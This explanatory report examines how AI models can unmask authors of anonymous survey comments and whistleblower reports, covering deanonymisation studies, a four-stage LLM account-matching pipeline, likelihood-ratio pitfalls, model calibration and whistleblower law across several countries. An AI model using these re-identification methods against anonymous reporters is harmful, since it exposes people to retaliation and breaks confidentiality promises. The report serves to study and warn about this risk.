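At work, an ordinary employee writes mostly in chat channels, emails and internal documents, which developers can't collect from the public web. Unless she also writes in public, a model has had little chance to connect her name with her writing. In this respect she resembles the Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated unfamiliar and almost never identified. Her survey comment is also likely to be much shorter than the 200-word minimum Desai and colleagues set for Reddit comments, which should make her even harder to recognise.

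Some employees are exceptions. A software engineer who posts daily in a programming forum, or a researcher who has published many papers, may be recognisable even if the rest of the team isn't. A model could also name that person for a comment someone else wrote, as Opus 4.7 named Piper for her friend's messages. If one member of the invented team writes a popular blog, he could come under suspicion because he is the only one whose writing was in the model's training data.

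Piper expects the protection to be temporary, and predicted in April that within a year or two a company would be able to paste a detailed Glassdoor review into an AI and learn who wrote it. Results since then support her prediction for people who have written a fair amount in public, because newer models identify more of them, and longer reasoning helps a model identify some people it has little information about. The results support it less for people with no public writing, since even Fable 5.2 at its highest setting identified few of the people it had no information about.

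However, her employer doesn't need the assistant to recognise her writing unaided, because the HR analyst can give it the chat archive for comparison. The employer could also train a model on the archive, which might enable it to recognise the writing of everyone on staff, but none of these experiments tested that.

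## Finding a person through the details of an anonymous account

Linkage means connecting an anonymous text to a person by matching details in it with other records, such as a staff list, a LinkedIn profile or a published paper. It doesn't require samples of the person's writing or a model that learned that writing in training. It can work even on an employee who has never posted anything online, as long as somebody has recorded where she works and what she does.

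### How harmless details add up

Details that identify nobody on their own can identify somebody together. In a classic result that Lermen and colleagues cite in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Researchers call such details quasi-identifiers. If the details are unrelated to each other, the expected number of people who fit all of them is

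*N* × *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ

where *N* is the size of the candidate pool and each *f* is the share of the pool that fits one detail. Three details that each fit one person in ten would cut a pool of 1,000 to an average of one.

At work, details are usually related, so this formula can mislead. Suppose the invented company has 600 employees and its hotline receives an unsigned report that a supplier billed twice for one delivery, and that the finance director told people on a call to approve both invoices. Forty employees can open that supplier's invoices, and nine were on the call. The formula gives 600 × 40/600 × 9/600, or 0.6 people. The actual number in the company's records might be three, because people who handle invoices are more likely to join finance calls. Three is still few enough for the director to start guessing, and he would guess wrong if the writer had only heard about the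 call from a colleague.

In *protecting employee survey confidentiality*, the survey company Great Place To Work doesn't promise true anonymity because a respondent might begin a comment with "As the only llama wrangler". Few people identify themselves so clearly, but less distinctive details can also identify someone when combined. *Expatriate Nurses' Experiences of Psychological Safety and Cultural Adaptation* describes interviews with 17 nurses at three Saudi hospitals, where a quotation could have identified a nurse if it appeared with their nationality, workplace and speciality. The researchers therefore reported the nurses' backgrounds only as totals for the whole sample and never attached that combination of details to a quotation.

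### Why a whistleblower can't rewrite the details away

A whistleblower can have a chatbot disguise her style, but the content of her report can still identify her, as Staufer, Pallas and Berendt (2024) point out in *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle*. Only a few people may have seen the events she describes. But if she leaves out what happened, when and to whom, an investigator has nothing to check.

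The NSW Ombudsman's *Dealing with anonymous and de-identified voluntary PIDs* (2026), a guideline for public agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, recommends telling reporters who can't be contacted to provide everything they know, including potential witnesses and documents. It also tells agencies to assess whether they could easily attribute the information to a known official. Both recommendations are sensible, but the more detail a reporter provides, the easier she is to identify.

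A whistleblower may also have revealed herself before she wrote anything. Gold's *Anonymity*, an article adapted from a 2017 guide for journalists, says that more than 95% of whistleblowers first try to solve the problem internally. Managers may then remember who raised it. Even when nobody raised it internally, Gold writes, the details of a disclosure often point to one employee's job and expertise. The NSW Ombudsman tells agencies to check whether anyone has complained about the same wrongdoing before, and whether colleagues might suspect someone who didn't write the report. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* says that a whistleblower's identity also becomes harder to keep confidential as more people learn of the report.

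An AI assistant becomes useful when the relevant details are scattered across calendars, invoices and access logs that nobody has time to read. A manager who remembers the earlier complaint doesn't need one. Lermen and colleagues similarly argue that, on the internet, language models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but make the search much less work.

### Matching online accounts to people

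Lermen and colleagues first tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their forum pages, so the researchers knew who they were. A model summarised each user's posts as a set of facts about their career, interests and background, and removed names, usernames and web addresses. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person from the summary. It named 226 people correctly (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for 86. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

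The agent did worse on people whose posts contained fewer specific details. Among 36 Reddit users who had shared their LinkedIn profiles in a forum about software careers, it identified nine and named the wrong person for one. Many of these users discussed general software topics without mentioning an employer or a project. Among 25 academics on Reddit, whose research interests are more distinctive, it identified 13 and named the wrong person for five.

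The researchers then built a system for matching in bulk. It starts from a known person's LinkedIn profile and looks for that person's Hacker News account, as an employer might if it wanted to know what an employee posts under a pseudonym. The system works in four stages:

1. A model extracts biographical details from each user's posts and writes a short profile.
2. Software converts every profile into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
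3. One model picks the most likely account from those 100, and a stronger one, GPT-5.2, checks the match.
4. The system reports the match only if the second model's confidence is above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer names, but more of them are right.

The table shows the system's recall (the share of accounts it correctly found) at 90% precision. "Search alone" stops after the second stage and reports the closest account.

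| Accounts in the pool | Search alone | With model reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |

A forum user's posting history contains many more details than a survey comment, so the 90% figure for a pool of 10 doesn't apply to survey comments from a small team.

For comparison, Lermen and colleagues adapted an older method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had used to match anonymous Netflix ratings with public film profiles. It describes each person by a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and gives rare attributes more weight:

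similarity = (total weight of attributes both profiles have) / (total weight of attributes either profile has)

weight of an attribute = 1 / ln(1 + *c*)

Here *c* is the number of users who have the attribute. An employer that 10 users mention counts nearly four times as much as one that 10,000 mention. At 90% precision, this method found 0.1% of the accounts, even though a language model had extracted the attributes from the posts. One likely reason is that a fixed list of attributes leaves out most of what makes people distinctive, such as an unusual project or a change of career.

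Another test shows more directly how people become easier to identify as they reveal more details. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had written about films in both a general forum and more specialised ones, and treated each user's posts in the two places as if they came from two people. The system then tried to match them by comparing only their opinions of films. When 90% of the matches it proposed were right, it had correctly matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

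All these figures may overstate how well the method works on people who are trying to hide. The Hacker News users had made their names public, so they had little reason to be careful about what else they revealed. But models newer than GPT-5.2 would probably do better on the same accounts.

### Interviews about people's work

An interview about someone's job resembles a workplace complaint more than a forum history does. In December 2025, after redacting some details, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI had asked people how they use AI at work. The participants included 125 scientists, whom the AI asked to describe a recent research project from first idea to final result.

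Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to pick out 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent with web search then looked for matching publications, and Li checked the strongest matches by hand and confirmed six. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author and so identified the interviewee. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to those authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

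In several cases, the scientist revealed details gradually in response to the AI interviewer's follow-up questions, and together those details made the project identifiable. An investigator who questions an anonymous reporter through a hotline could unintentionally draw out identifying details in the same way.

Being identified could hurt these scientists at work. Some had criticised colleagues, and some had described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

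Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists, chosen because they had talked about their past research. It named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of these names correct and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted them.

Li matched 25% of the interviews that the agent attempted, or 4.8% of all 125 scientists. For Lermen and colleagues the figures are 27% and 7.2%, and their online summary of the study gives the lower one. The higher percentages cover only scientists who described work that a search engine might find, while the lower ones also include people whom neither study tried to identify. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants' names, so these counts depend on the researchers' own judgement that a match was right.

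### AgentDoxx: 822 interviews with known subjects

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) measures success rates on 822 synthetic interviews about real people whose identities the researchers knew. Each person had answered questions from the public on Reddit's r/IAmA forum and linked to websites about themselves. One model extracted facts about each person from those websites, and another wrote an interview in which the person answered eight questions about using AI at work, with names and other direct identifiers removed or replaced by descriptions. Thirty human judges couldn't tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones.

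Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, and told the models to identify the interviewee. The best five named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. Two of these used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

A model wrote all the interviews, so they contained none of the subjects' own writing style, and the models trying to identify the subjects had to rely on content. This is strong evidence that having a chatbot rewrite a detailed account doesn't make it anonymous.

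Three open-weight models also identified 15% to 28% of the subjects without any web search. They did so by recalling facts about a person's life and work, which is a different kind of recognition from the one that exposed peer reviewers. Even when search was available, the models often put the right name in their first query and used the search to confirm it.

For subjects the models didn't already know, the main difficulty was finding the right web page. Once a person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified that person in 91.2% of cases, but even the most successful configuration's searches returned the name in only 53.3% of interviews. The configurations also identified professors more often than actors, averaging 51% and 6% respectively when counting only names given with high confidence. A professor's university, field and publications are easy to look up and together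 may fit only one person, whereas many actors share the credits for the same film.

### Why real interviews produced far fewer matches

Wen and Li also searched for the people behind all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and counted 43 matches, or 3.4%. Several differences could explain why this rate is so far below 48%.

The most important difference is probably who the subjects were. People who invite questions on r/IAmA and link to their own websites are easy to find online. The synthetic sample included 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 founders or chief executives, but 1,000 of the real interviews were with members of the general workforce, many of whom may have little about their work online. Among the real interviews, matches were more common for scientists than for other workers.

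The model that wrote the synthetic interviews was also told to include as many facts from public web pages as would fit naturally, so the interviews deliberately contained details that would lead a search to the right person. A real interviewee may talk only about tasks that no website mentions.

Wen and Li also counted matches differently for synthetic and real interviews. A synthetic interview counted as identified if the right name appeared anywhere in a model's list of candidates from one run. For a real interview, the same person had to come up in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. They also ran the real interviews through a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, which wasn't among the 15 configurations. Its first pass produced high-confidence results for 124 transcripts, but 60 of those results pointed to Anthropic's published dataset instead of a person.

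Nobody has run the same model under the same rules on both sets, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed. Wen and Li warn against reading their synthetic results as an estimate of the risk to the general population. The 3.4% figure is more relevant to an ordinary worker whom a stranger tries to trace through the web, although stronger models and a looser rule would probably raise it.

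### What changes when the employer is searching

Sociologists distinguish between external confidentiality, which protects participants from outsiders, and internal confidentiality, which keeps people in the same setting, such as an employer and its staff, from recognising each other. *Ethical challenges in qualitative sociology*, a literature review, found that researchers mainly report difficulties with the internal kind, including in hospitals, prisons and factories. *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them* explains that researchers can leave in a phrase or small detail that means nothing to them but lets insiders recognise the person.

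The online experiments could therefore underestimate what an employer can do with a detailed report. The employer already knows who the candidates are and has private records of who worked on what, so it avoids the step at which the AgentDoxx models most often failed. If the HR assistant at the invented company had been able to read the rota, it could have looked up who covers the Porto client. This works only if the records cover the events in the report and the report came from one of the candidates.

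The same experiments could just as easily overestimate the risk for a short survey comment. Each synthetic interview contained about 800 words of answers, and the Hacker News profiles drew on years of posts. A comment like "Meetings run too long" contains almost nothing to match against an employer's records, however good those records are.

No published study appears to have tested either style matching or linkage on real employee-survey comments. The closest thing to direct evidence is a Qualtrics manager's anecdote about his own team in TechTarget's *Generative AI could make employee surveys truly anonymous*. A proper test would need comments whose writers are known, but the survey vendors and employers that hold those records have usually promised not to reveal who wrote what. With respondents' consent, a vendor could run the test and publish only totals, as in the ICML test. It could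 also measure how much the results change when the model has the employer's rotas and project records.

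## What a match proves about one employee

Suppose the HR assistant compares the comment about the rota with the whole team's chat messages and names Marta, one of the 12, as the best match. That alone proves little, because somebody on the team has to be the best match, even if nobody's writing is much like the comment. The analyst also needs to know how much better the comment fits Marta than it fits her colleagues, and how many colleagues there are.

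### From resemblance to probability

Forensic scientists express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two competing hypotheses:

LR = P(evidence | Marta wrote the comment) / P(evidence | a colleague wrote it)

Suppose the ratio is 10 against each of her colleagues. The comment's style is then ten times as probable if Marta wrote it as it would be if any particular colleague had. This doesn't mean that Marta is ten times as likely to be the writer as not to be. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), a paper on authorship verification, gives the rule that connects the two:

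odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × LR

If all 12 members were equally likely to be the writer beforehand, the odds on Marta were 1 to 11. The match raises them to 10 to 11, a probability of 10/21, or 48%. Although Marta is by far the best match, it's slightly more likely that one of the other 11 wrote the comment.

If each of the *N* people in a pool starts out equally likely to be the author, a match with likelihood ratio LR gives a probability of LR / (LR + *N* − 1) that the matched employee wrote the text. The same resemblance therefore gives a much lower probability in a large pool.

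| Candidate pool | Odds before | Odds after | Probability that Marta is the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of 200 | 1 to 199 | 10 to 199 | 5% |
| Team of 12 | 1 to 11 | 10 to 11 | 48% |
| Four people in the department who fit the metadata | 1 to 3 | 10 to 3 | 77% |

In the last row, metadata such as office and length of service narrows the candidates from the department's 200 people to four. This multiplies the odds that Marta is the author by about 66, while the match with her writing style multiplies them by only 10. To be 95% sure from style alone, the analyst would need a ratio of 209 in the team of 12 and about 3,800 in the whole department.

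### When the assumptions fail

These figures assume that the pool contains the writer, that everyone in it was equally likely to be the writer before the clues were considered, and that the clues are independent.

Marta may have been less likely than the others to have written the anonymous text. If she was on leave for most of the survey period, the analyst might give her a 2% chance before comparing any writing, and a ratio of 10 would raise that to only 17%. With the same style evidence, a manager who started at 50% would end up at 91%. If he suspected her because he had noticed that she writes "whilst", he has also counted that clue twice.

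Clues often overlap. Suppose the metadata shows that the comment came from the London office, which has four people, and the ratio of 10 depends entirely on the word "whilst". The word may be distinctive in an international department of 200, but if all four Londoners write it, it doesn't help tell them apart. The ratio among them is then 1, and the probability stays at 25% instead of rising to 77%. Clues within the text can overlap too. British writers tend to use both "whilst" and "organise", so the two words aren't independent clues. Treating them as independent, with a ratio of 10 each, would give a combined ratio of 100 and a probability of 90% in the team of 12, which is too high.

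The writer may also be missing from the pool, perhaps because HR recorded a start date wrongly. Assuming the comment fits Marta ten times as well as it fits anyone else, inside or outside the pool, a 20% chance that the metadata excluded the real writer lowers her probability from 77% to 71%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 59%. An analyst who ignores this possibility will calculate 77% even when the writer is outside the pool.

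### Attributing 30 comments at once

An employer that uses an assistant on a whole survey will probably judge the assistant by its precision. If precision is 90% and the assistant names a writer for each of 30 comments, it will attribute about three of them to the wrong person, and the analyst won't know which three. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 names are right is about 4%. If they aren't, one colleague whose style resembles several other people's could be wrongly named as the writer of all three.

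Precision can also vary greatly between groups of people. In AgentDoxx, the test with synthetic interviews, Wen and Li found that the names models gave with high confidence were right 90% of the time for professors but only 48% of the time for actors. At 48% precision, about 16 of the 30 comments would be matched to the wrong person.

### How far to trust a model's confidence

Models can output a confidence level with each name, which could help an analyst discard the weakest matches. This works best if the model is well calibrated. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) explains calibration with weather forecasts. When a well-calibrated forecaster says there's a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time.

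The table compares stated confidence with accuracy on the public stories, papers, journal reviews and Reddit comments that Desai and colleagues used.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Answers that were right | Answers with confidence of 25% or more | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | 25.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.2% |
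| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | 26.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | 16.0% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.8% | 5.4% | 72.0% | 7.4% |

Fable 5.2 understated its confidence. It stated only 27% when it correctly named the wellbeing researcher who had reviewed a paper for *Nature Sustainability*. It was right 87% of the time when it stated 25% or more and, judging from the table, only about 7% of the time when it stated less. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more. An analyst who applied the same 25% cut-off to DeepSeek's answers would get the wrong name 93% of the time.

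Wen and Li's models rated their confidence in words. For six configurations with web search, counting only names rated "high" or "very high" raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. But these labels don't mean the same thing for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it rated its confidence "very high", but 44% of the time when it rated it "high".

A model's calibration can also depend on its tools. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash rated its confidence "very high", it was right 99% of the time with web search and 55% without it. Yet it was confident more often without search, rating 61% of names "high" or "very high", compared with 15% with search. An operator that tested an assistant with search and then switched search off could therefore badly overestimate how reliable its matches are.

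Neither study used survey comments, so these figures may not carry over to a team like Marta's.

Models also name specific people when they are wrong. Sometimes the right name appeared in the search results of Wen and Li's models, but the model gave a different answer. In 81.6% of those cases, it linked the wrong person to the interview by name.

Another of their tests suggests one way this could happen at work. Wen and Li replaced true details in 143 interviews with plausible false ones, such as a different place or employer. This cut the average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. But several models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and kept their candidate. That was right in this test, because the contradictory details were false. In a real investigation, a contradiction may mean that the candidate didn't write the comment. If the comment describes a meeting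 that Marta missed, an assistant that dismisses the mismatch as an error discards the best evidence that she wasn't the author.

### Shared jargon, imitation and joint authorship

People who work together pick up each other's abbreviations and turns of phrase. Suppose the comment fits both Marta and her closest colleague ten times as well as it fits any of the other ten members. Marta and the colleague then each have a 33% chance (10/30) of having written it, and there's a 33% chance that neither did. An analyst who compares the comment only with Marta's messages won't notice that it fits the colleague equally well.

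Somebody might also imitate Marta, which limits how strong any style evidence against her can be. If 1% of her colleagues' comments were perfect imitations of her style, the evidence would be at least 1% as probable if a colleague wrote the comment as if Marta did. The likelihood ratio therefore couldn't exceed 100, however closely the comment matched. Desai and colleagues' imitation test suggests that a model can't imitate an ordinary employee from memory alone. Opus 5.5 never recognised its own imitations of the 149 Reddit users it neither knew well nor could identify from real comments. But it had only their usernames, whereas a colleague could give an assistant hundreds of Marta's chat messages to copy.

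Some texts have no single author. Two people may write a complaint together, or a union representative may write down what a colleague told her. In the second case, the style would point to the representative and the details to the colleague. An analyst could look for places where the style changes, but *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) warns that changes of topic or genre can cause false alarms and that AI editing may smooth over the transitions between human writers.

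### Reports drafted with AI

Until recently, employees rarely used AI to write complaints and hotline reports, but the practice "is quickly becoming routine", according to a commentary for employers published by Mondaq, a legal news site. Such reports are often long, formal and structured, with numbered allegations and legal terms. The commentary warns investigators that the language may not be the complainant's own.

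*The Assistant Erased You* (2026) measures an "idiolect erasure rate", the drop in a system's attribution accuracy after an AI assistant has rewritten the texts. An idiolect is one person's particular way of using language. Rewriting substantially weakened the signs of authorship in messages between people, but had much less effect where the topic revealed the author. The writers in this scenario only want clearer or more polite prose, and lose some of their recognisable style as a side effect.

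Using AI for part of the writing also seems to make a writer harder to identify. When a detector labelled a journal review as a mix of human and AI writing, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 23.8% of cases, about half its rate for reviews labelled as human-written.

An analyst can't set AI-drafted comments aside, because she may not recognise them. *The Assistant Erased You* describes a "double erasure", in which a text becomes hard to attribute to its author and hard to identify as AI-assisted. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) raises a similar concern, that AI revision may change the features stylometry depends on without leaving visible traces. If Marta has an AI polish her chat messages, she could become the best match for a comment that a colleague wrote with the same AI.

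AI can distort the content as well. The Mondaq commentary says that AI tools may fill gaps or present uncertain information as settled. Suppose the writer in the earlier double-invoice example tells a chatbot that he heard about the finance director's call from a colleague, and the chatbot drafts the report as if he had been on the call. An investigator who suspects only the nine people on the call has excluded the real writer, so anyone the investigator accuses of writing the report will be innocent.

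### What forensic linguists require

According to Barlow and colleagues, the likelihood ratio is now the endorsed standard for evaluating evidence across forensic science. Its use is firmly established for DNA but still fairly new for texts. A high similarity score isn't enough, because the expert also has to consider how probable the evidence would be if the suspect didn't write the text. The expert reports how strong the evidence is, and the court weighs it against everything else known about the case.

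Most authorship methods produce a similarity score, which the expert must convert into a calibrated likelihood ratio. Experts usually do this by collecting pairs of texts whose authors are known, some pairs by the same person and some by different people, and fitting a statistical model to their scores. These texts should resemble the ones in the case, but experts disagree about how closely, and suitable texts can be hard to find. For example, few people have a collection of threatening letters by known authors.

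The expert then has to test the result on further pairs. The standard measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

*C*ₗₗᵣ = ½ [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-author pairs ]

A lower score is better. A ratio of 10 adds a penalty of 0.14 if the same person wrote both texts, but 3.46 if different people did, so the measure heavily penalises strong evidence against the wrong person. A method that always gives a ratio of 1 is useless and scores 1. Barlow and colleagues note that there's no agreed value for a good score. They propose corrections that don't need a separate calibration model. The better one beat the usual method in about 45% of tests across 15 collections of texts, including emails and chat logs.

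If an AI may have helped write a text, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* recommends treating AI involvement as a competing hypothesis, reporting uncertainty, and validating the method on texts of the same genre.

An AI answer such as "probably Marta, 80% confident" meets none of these requirements. The percentage combines the style evidence with an unstated assumption about who was likely to complain, so the analyst can't check either part. The company can't validate the method either, because it has no survey comments by known employees. In court, an expert must explain each choice in terms that jurors can follow, and an opposing expert can dispute it, but Marta may never find out that anyone compared her messages with the comment.

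### Why accuracy doesn't settle legitimacy

If the match is wrong, Marta might lose a promotion over a comment she didn't write, and she would have difficulty proving that she didn't. In a closed pool, even a convincing denial shifts suspicion onto the others. If the pool has four people and Marta clears herself, the chance that each of the other three wrote the comment rises from 25% to 33% before the analyst has compared any of their writing.

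If the match is right, the company has exposed an employee it promised to keep anonymous, and she may face retaliation even where the law forbids it. With better models, companies would accuse fewer innocent people but expose more of the employees who relied on that promise.

When Fable 5.2 refused, the reason it cited most often was the risk of naming the wrong person. That is a good reason when a match is weak, but it becomes less persuasive as accuracy improves. The writer's interest in staying anonymous doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

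## How whistleblower law protects a reporter's identity

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing that meets the legal conditions for protecting the person who made it. The comment about the rota probably isn't one, because an unfair rota rarely breaks the law. The hotline report about a supplier that billed twice, and a finance director who told people to approve both invoices, is much more likely to qualify. The reporter doesn't usually have to be right. Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Enhancing Whistleblower Protections) Act 2019*, for example, protects people who have "reasonable grounds to suspect" misconduct, so an employee who had only heard about the director's call from a colleague might still be protected.

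Whistleblower laws offer up to three protections. A duty of confidentiality bars people who know the reporter's name from telling others. A right to report anonymously lets her withhold her name from everyone. A ban on retaliation forbids her employer from punishing her. An employer could comply with a narrow reading of all three and still try to work out who she is.

Suppose the finance director asks an HR analyst to find out who wrote the double-invoice report. The analyst has the company's AI assistant compare the report's style with emails from the 40 people who can open that supplier's invoices. The assistant names an employee, and the analyst tells the director. If the director then blocks her promotion, he breaks every law described below that covers her and her report. The laws differ much more on whether anyone may run the comparison.

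### The EU's duty of confidentiality

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. It covers breaches of EU law in fields such as public procurement, financial services and product safety. Fraud against a private company may fall outside those fields, so whether the double-invoice report qualifies depends on how far the country's own law goes beyond the directive.

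Article 16 of the EU Whistleblower Directive forbids disclosing a reporter's identity, without her explicit consent, to anyone except the authorised staff who receive or follow up on reports. The same rule covers any other information from which somebody could "directly or indirectly" deduce who she is. An investigator who tells a director that the report came from someone on a particular call could therefore breach Article 16 without giving a name. The article allows disclosure where EU or national law requires it for an official investigation or court proceedings and it is necessary and proportionate, but this exception doesn't cover a director who simply wants to know.

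In the example, the company is probably in breach before the assistant has compared anything, because the report contains details that point to a few people and the HR analyst who has it isn't authorised to handle reports. Running the assistant could cause a further breach if other staff can read its logs. The company is allowed to use an outside firm to handle reports, but that firm must also keep them confidential. A company that bought an assistant to summarise surveys may not have arranged this with the supplier.

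The case is harder when an authorised investigator runs the comparison himself and tells nobody the result. Article 16 forbids disclosure, and he has disclosed nothing. The reporter could still argue that a company that analyses reports for clues to who wrote them isn't running the secure, confidential channel that Article 9 requires. She could also rely on Article 19, which bans attempted retaliation as well as retaliation. That argument would be strong if he wanted her name so he could punish her, but much weaker if he only wanted to ask her for the invoice numbers. The EU's Court of Justice doesn't appear to have decided the point.

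Article 23 requires penalties for people who hinder reporting, retaliate, bring vexatious proceedings against reporters or breach the duty of confidentiality. It doesn't mention trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

The directive also leaves each country to decide whether organisations must accept anonymous reports. But under Article 6(3), people who reported anonymously and were later identified have the same protection against retaliation as people who signed their names, as long as they met the ordinary conditions for protection when they reported.

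### Spain and Japan forbid the search itself

Spain went further when it put the directive into national law. Its Law 2/2023 makes any action that tends to reveal the identity of a reporter who chose anonymity a very serious infringement, even if nobody learns who she is. A failed attempt to identify her by her writing style could therefore lead to a fine.

Japan has made similar amendments to its Whistleblower Protection Act, effective 1 December 2026. The Consumer Affairs Agency's *公益通報者保護法の改正について(協力依頼)* (2025), a notice to industry associations, lists a ban on searching for the reporter among the main changes. According to DLA Piper's *Amendments to the Whistleblower law in Japan create new obligations*, the ban covers "unjustified" attempts to identify whistleblowers. The new criminal penalties apply to dismissing or disciplining a reporter, with fines of up to 30 million yen for companies.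 If an employer dismisses or disciplines a reporter within a year of the report, the law presumes that the report was the reason.

A Japanese director would thus break the law by ordering the comparison, but he would risk those criminal penalties only if he then dismissed or disciplined someone. By contrast, staff whom a company designates to handle reports can be prosecuted for passing on information that identifies a reporter. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that revised guidelines require companies to warn these staff of this. Under the guidelines, companies should also tell their whole workforce what they do to prevent attempts to identify reporters, which a company would struggle to do truthfully if it had connected a style-matching tool to its hotline.

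Much will depend on which attempts to identify a reporter count as justified. The agency's 2021 guidelines already told companies to prevent searches for reporters unless they were unavoidable, for example because an important investigation couldn't proceed without knowing who reported. Investigators can often ask for missing facts through the hotline, but many anonymous reporters never return to it, so companies will sometimes be able to say they had no other way to continue. Even then, they'd have to explain why they needed to identify the reporter rather than check records such as invoices.

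### Australia: is working out a name the same as disclosing it?

Breaching a reporter's confidentiality carries criminal and civil penalties under section 1317AAE of Australia's *Corporations Act 2001*. The section applies to anyone who obtains her identity, or information likely to lead to her identification, because of a qualifying disclosure and passes it on without authorisation. She can consent to its release, and the recipient may also give it to certain authorities, or to a lawyer for advice.

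An investigator may share details other than the reporter's identity if this is reasonably necessary for investigating the report and he takes all reasonable steps to reduce the risk that somebody will identify her. This exception would let him show an invoice to an accountant. It's hard to see how it could cover giving the full report to an AI assistant and asking it to find the author, since the purpose of that request is to identify her.

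As worded, section 1317AAE forbids disclosing a whistleblower's identity but not discovering it. It is debatable whether an investigator who types the report into an AI tool that only he can see has disclosed anything to another person, but an analyst who runs the tool and tells a director the result clearly has. ASIC, the Australian companies regulator, goes further in its guide to whistleblower policies, which describes it as illegal to "identify a discloser" outside the exceptions, as well as to disclose information likely to lead to identification. A court would have to apply the Act rather than ASIC's paraphrase of it.

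ASIC tells potential reporters that they can raise concerns anonymously. To be protected, they still have to report a matter the Act covers to a person or organisation it lists. A purely personal grievance about work usually doesn't qualify, so an employee who complains about her own pay in a survey can't count on section 1317AAE to keep her identity confidential.

### The UK and the Barclays case

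Britain's general whistleblowing law contains neither a duty of confidentiality nor a right to report anonymously. Under Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a disclosure is protected if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it shows, for example, a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. Sexual harassment has also counted since April 2026. Other parts of the Act forbid employers from subjecting a worker to any detriment because of a protected disclosure, and make it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee mainly for making one.

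A reporter who wanted to challenge only the stylistic match would have to persuade an employment tribunal that the search was a detriment. She might succeed, because tribunals count treatment that a reasonable worker might consider disadvantageous. But she would first have to prove that she wrote the report, which would identify her to the company if the match had failed. The same problem discourages lawsuits over attempted unmasking in any country where enforcement depends on the reporter.

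The Barclays case shows that a regulator can act without knowing who the reporter is. In June 2016, Barclays received an anonymous letter, purportedly from a shareholder, that criticised the recruitment of a senior banker, Tim Main. Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, was a friend and former colleague of Main, and considered the letter an "unfair attack", according to Personnel Today. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written it. Colleagues advised him to stop, but he returned to the matter in July, wrongly believing that he was now free to pursue it. The bank sought help from the US Postal Service but never identified the writer.

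Two British regulators fined him anyway. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2018) imposed a fine of £321,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2018) imposed one of £321,230, both after a 30% discount for settling early. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. New York's financial regulator separately fined the bank $15 million.

Staley's case is the clearest example of someone being fined only for trying to identify a whistleblower. Nobody had lost a job, and no name had come out. However, the rule behind the fine isn't specific to whistleblowing. MinterEllison's *First case brought by the FCA and PRA under the SM&CR* (2018) explains that Staley breached Individual Conduct Rule 2, which requires people in regulated financial firms to act with due skill, care and diligence. The regulators' main criticism was that he had a conflict of interest, because the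 letter was about him, and should have kept his distance from the bank's investigation. They didn't find that he had acted without integrity.

For several years, Barclays also had to report annually to both regulators on its whistleblowing cases. The FCA required the bank to include any case in which it "has sought to identify any anonymous whistleblowers". According to the Bank of England, these measures ran until the end of 2020. If the regulators had considered every such attempt unlawful, they would probably have told Barclays to stop rather than to report them.

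A finance director at a British bank who asks an AI assistant to find out who wrote a report about him is in much the same position as Staley. A compliance officer who has no stake in the matter, has taken advice and has recorded his reasons might not breach the conduct rule. He would still have to consider the FCA's separate whistleblowing rules, which require larger banks and insurers to be able to handle reports from people who don't reveal their identity. Neither set of rules applies to an ordinary company, such as a retailer, where only the Employment Rights Act protects the reporter.

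### The United States: Halliburton and Rule 21F-17

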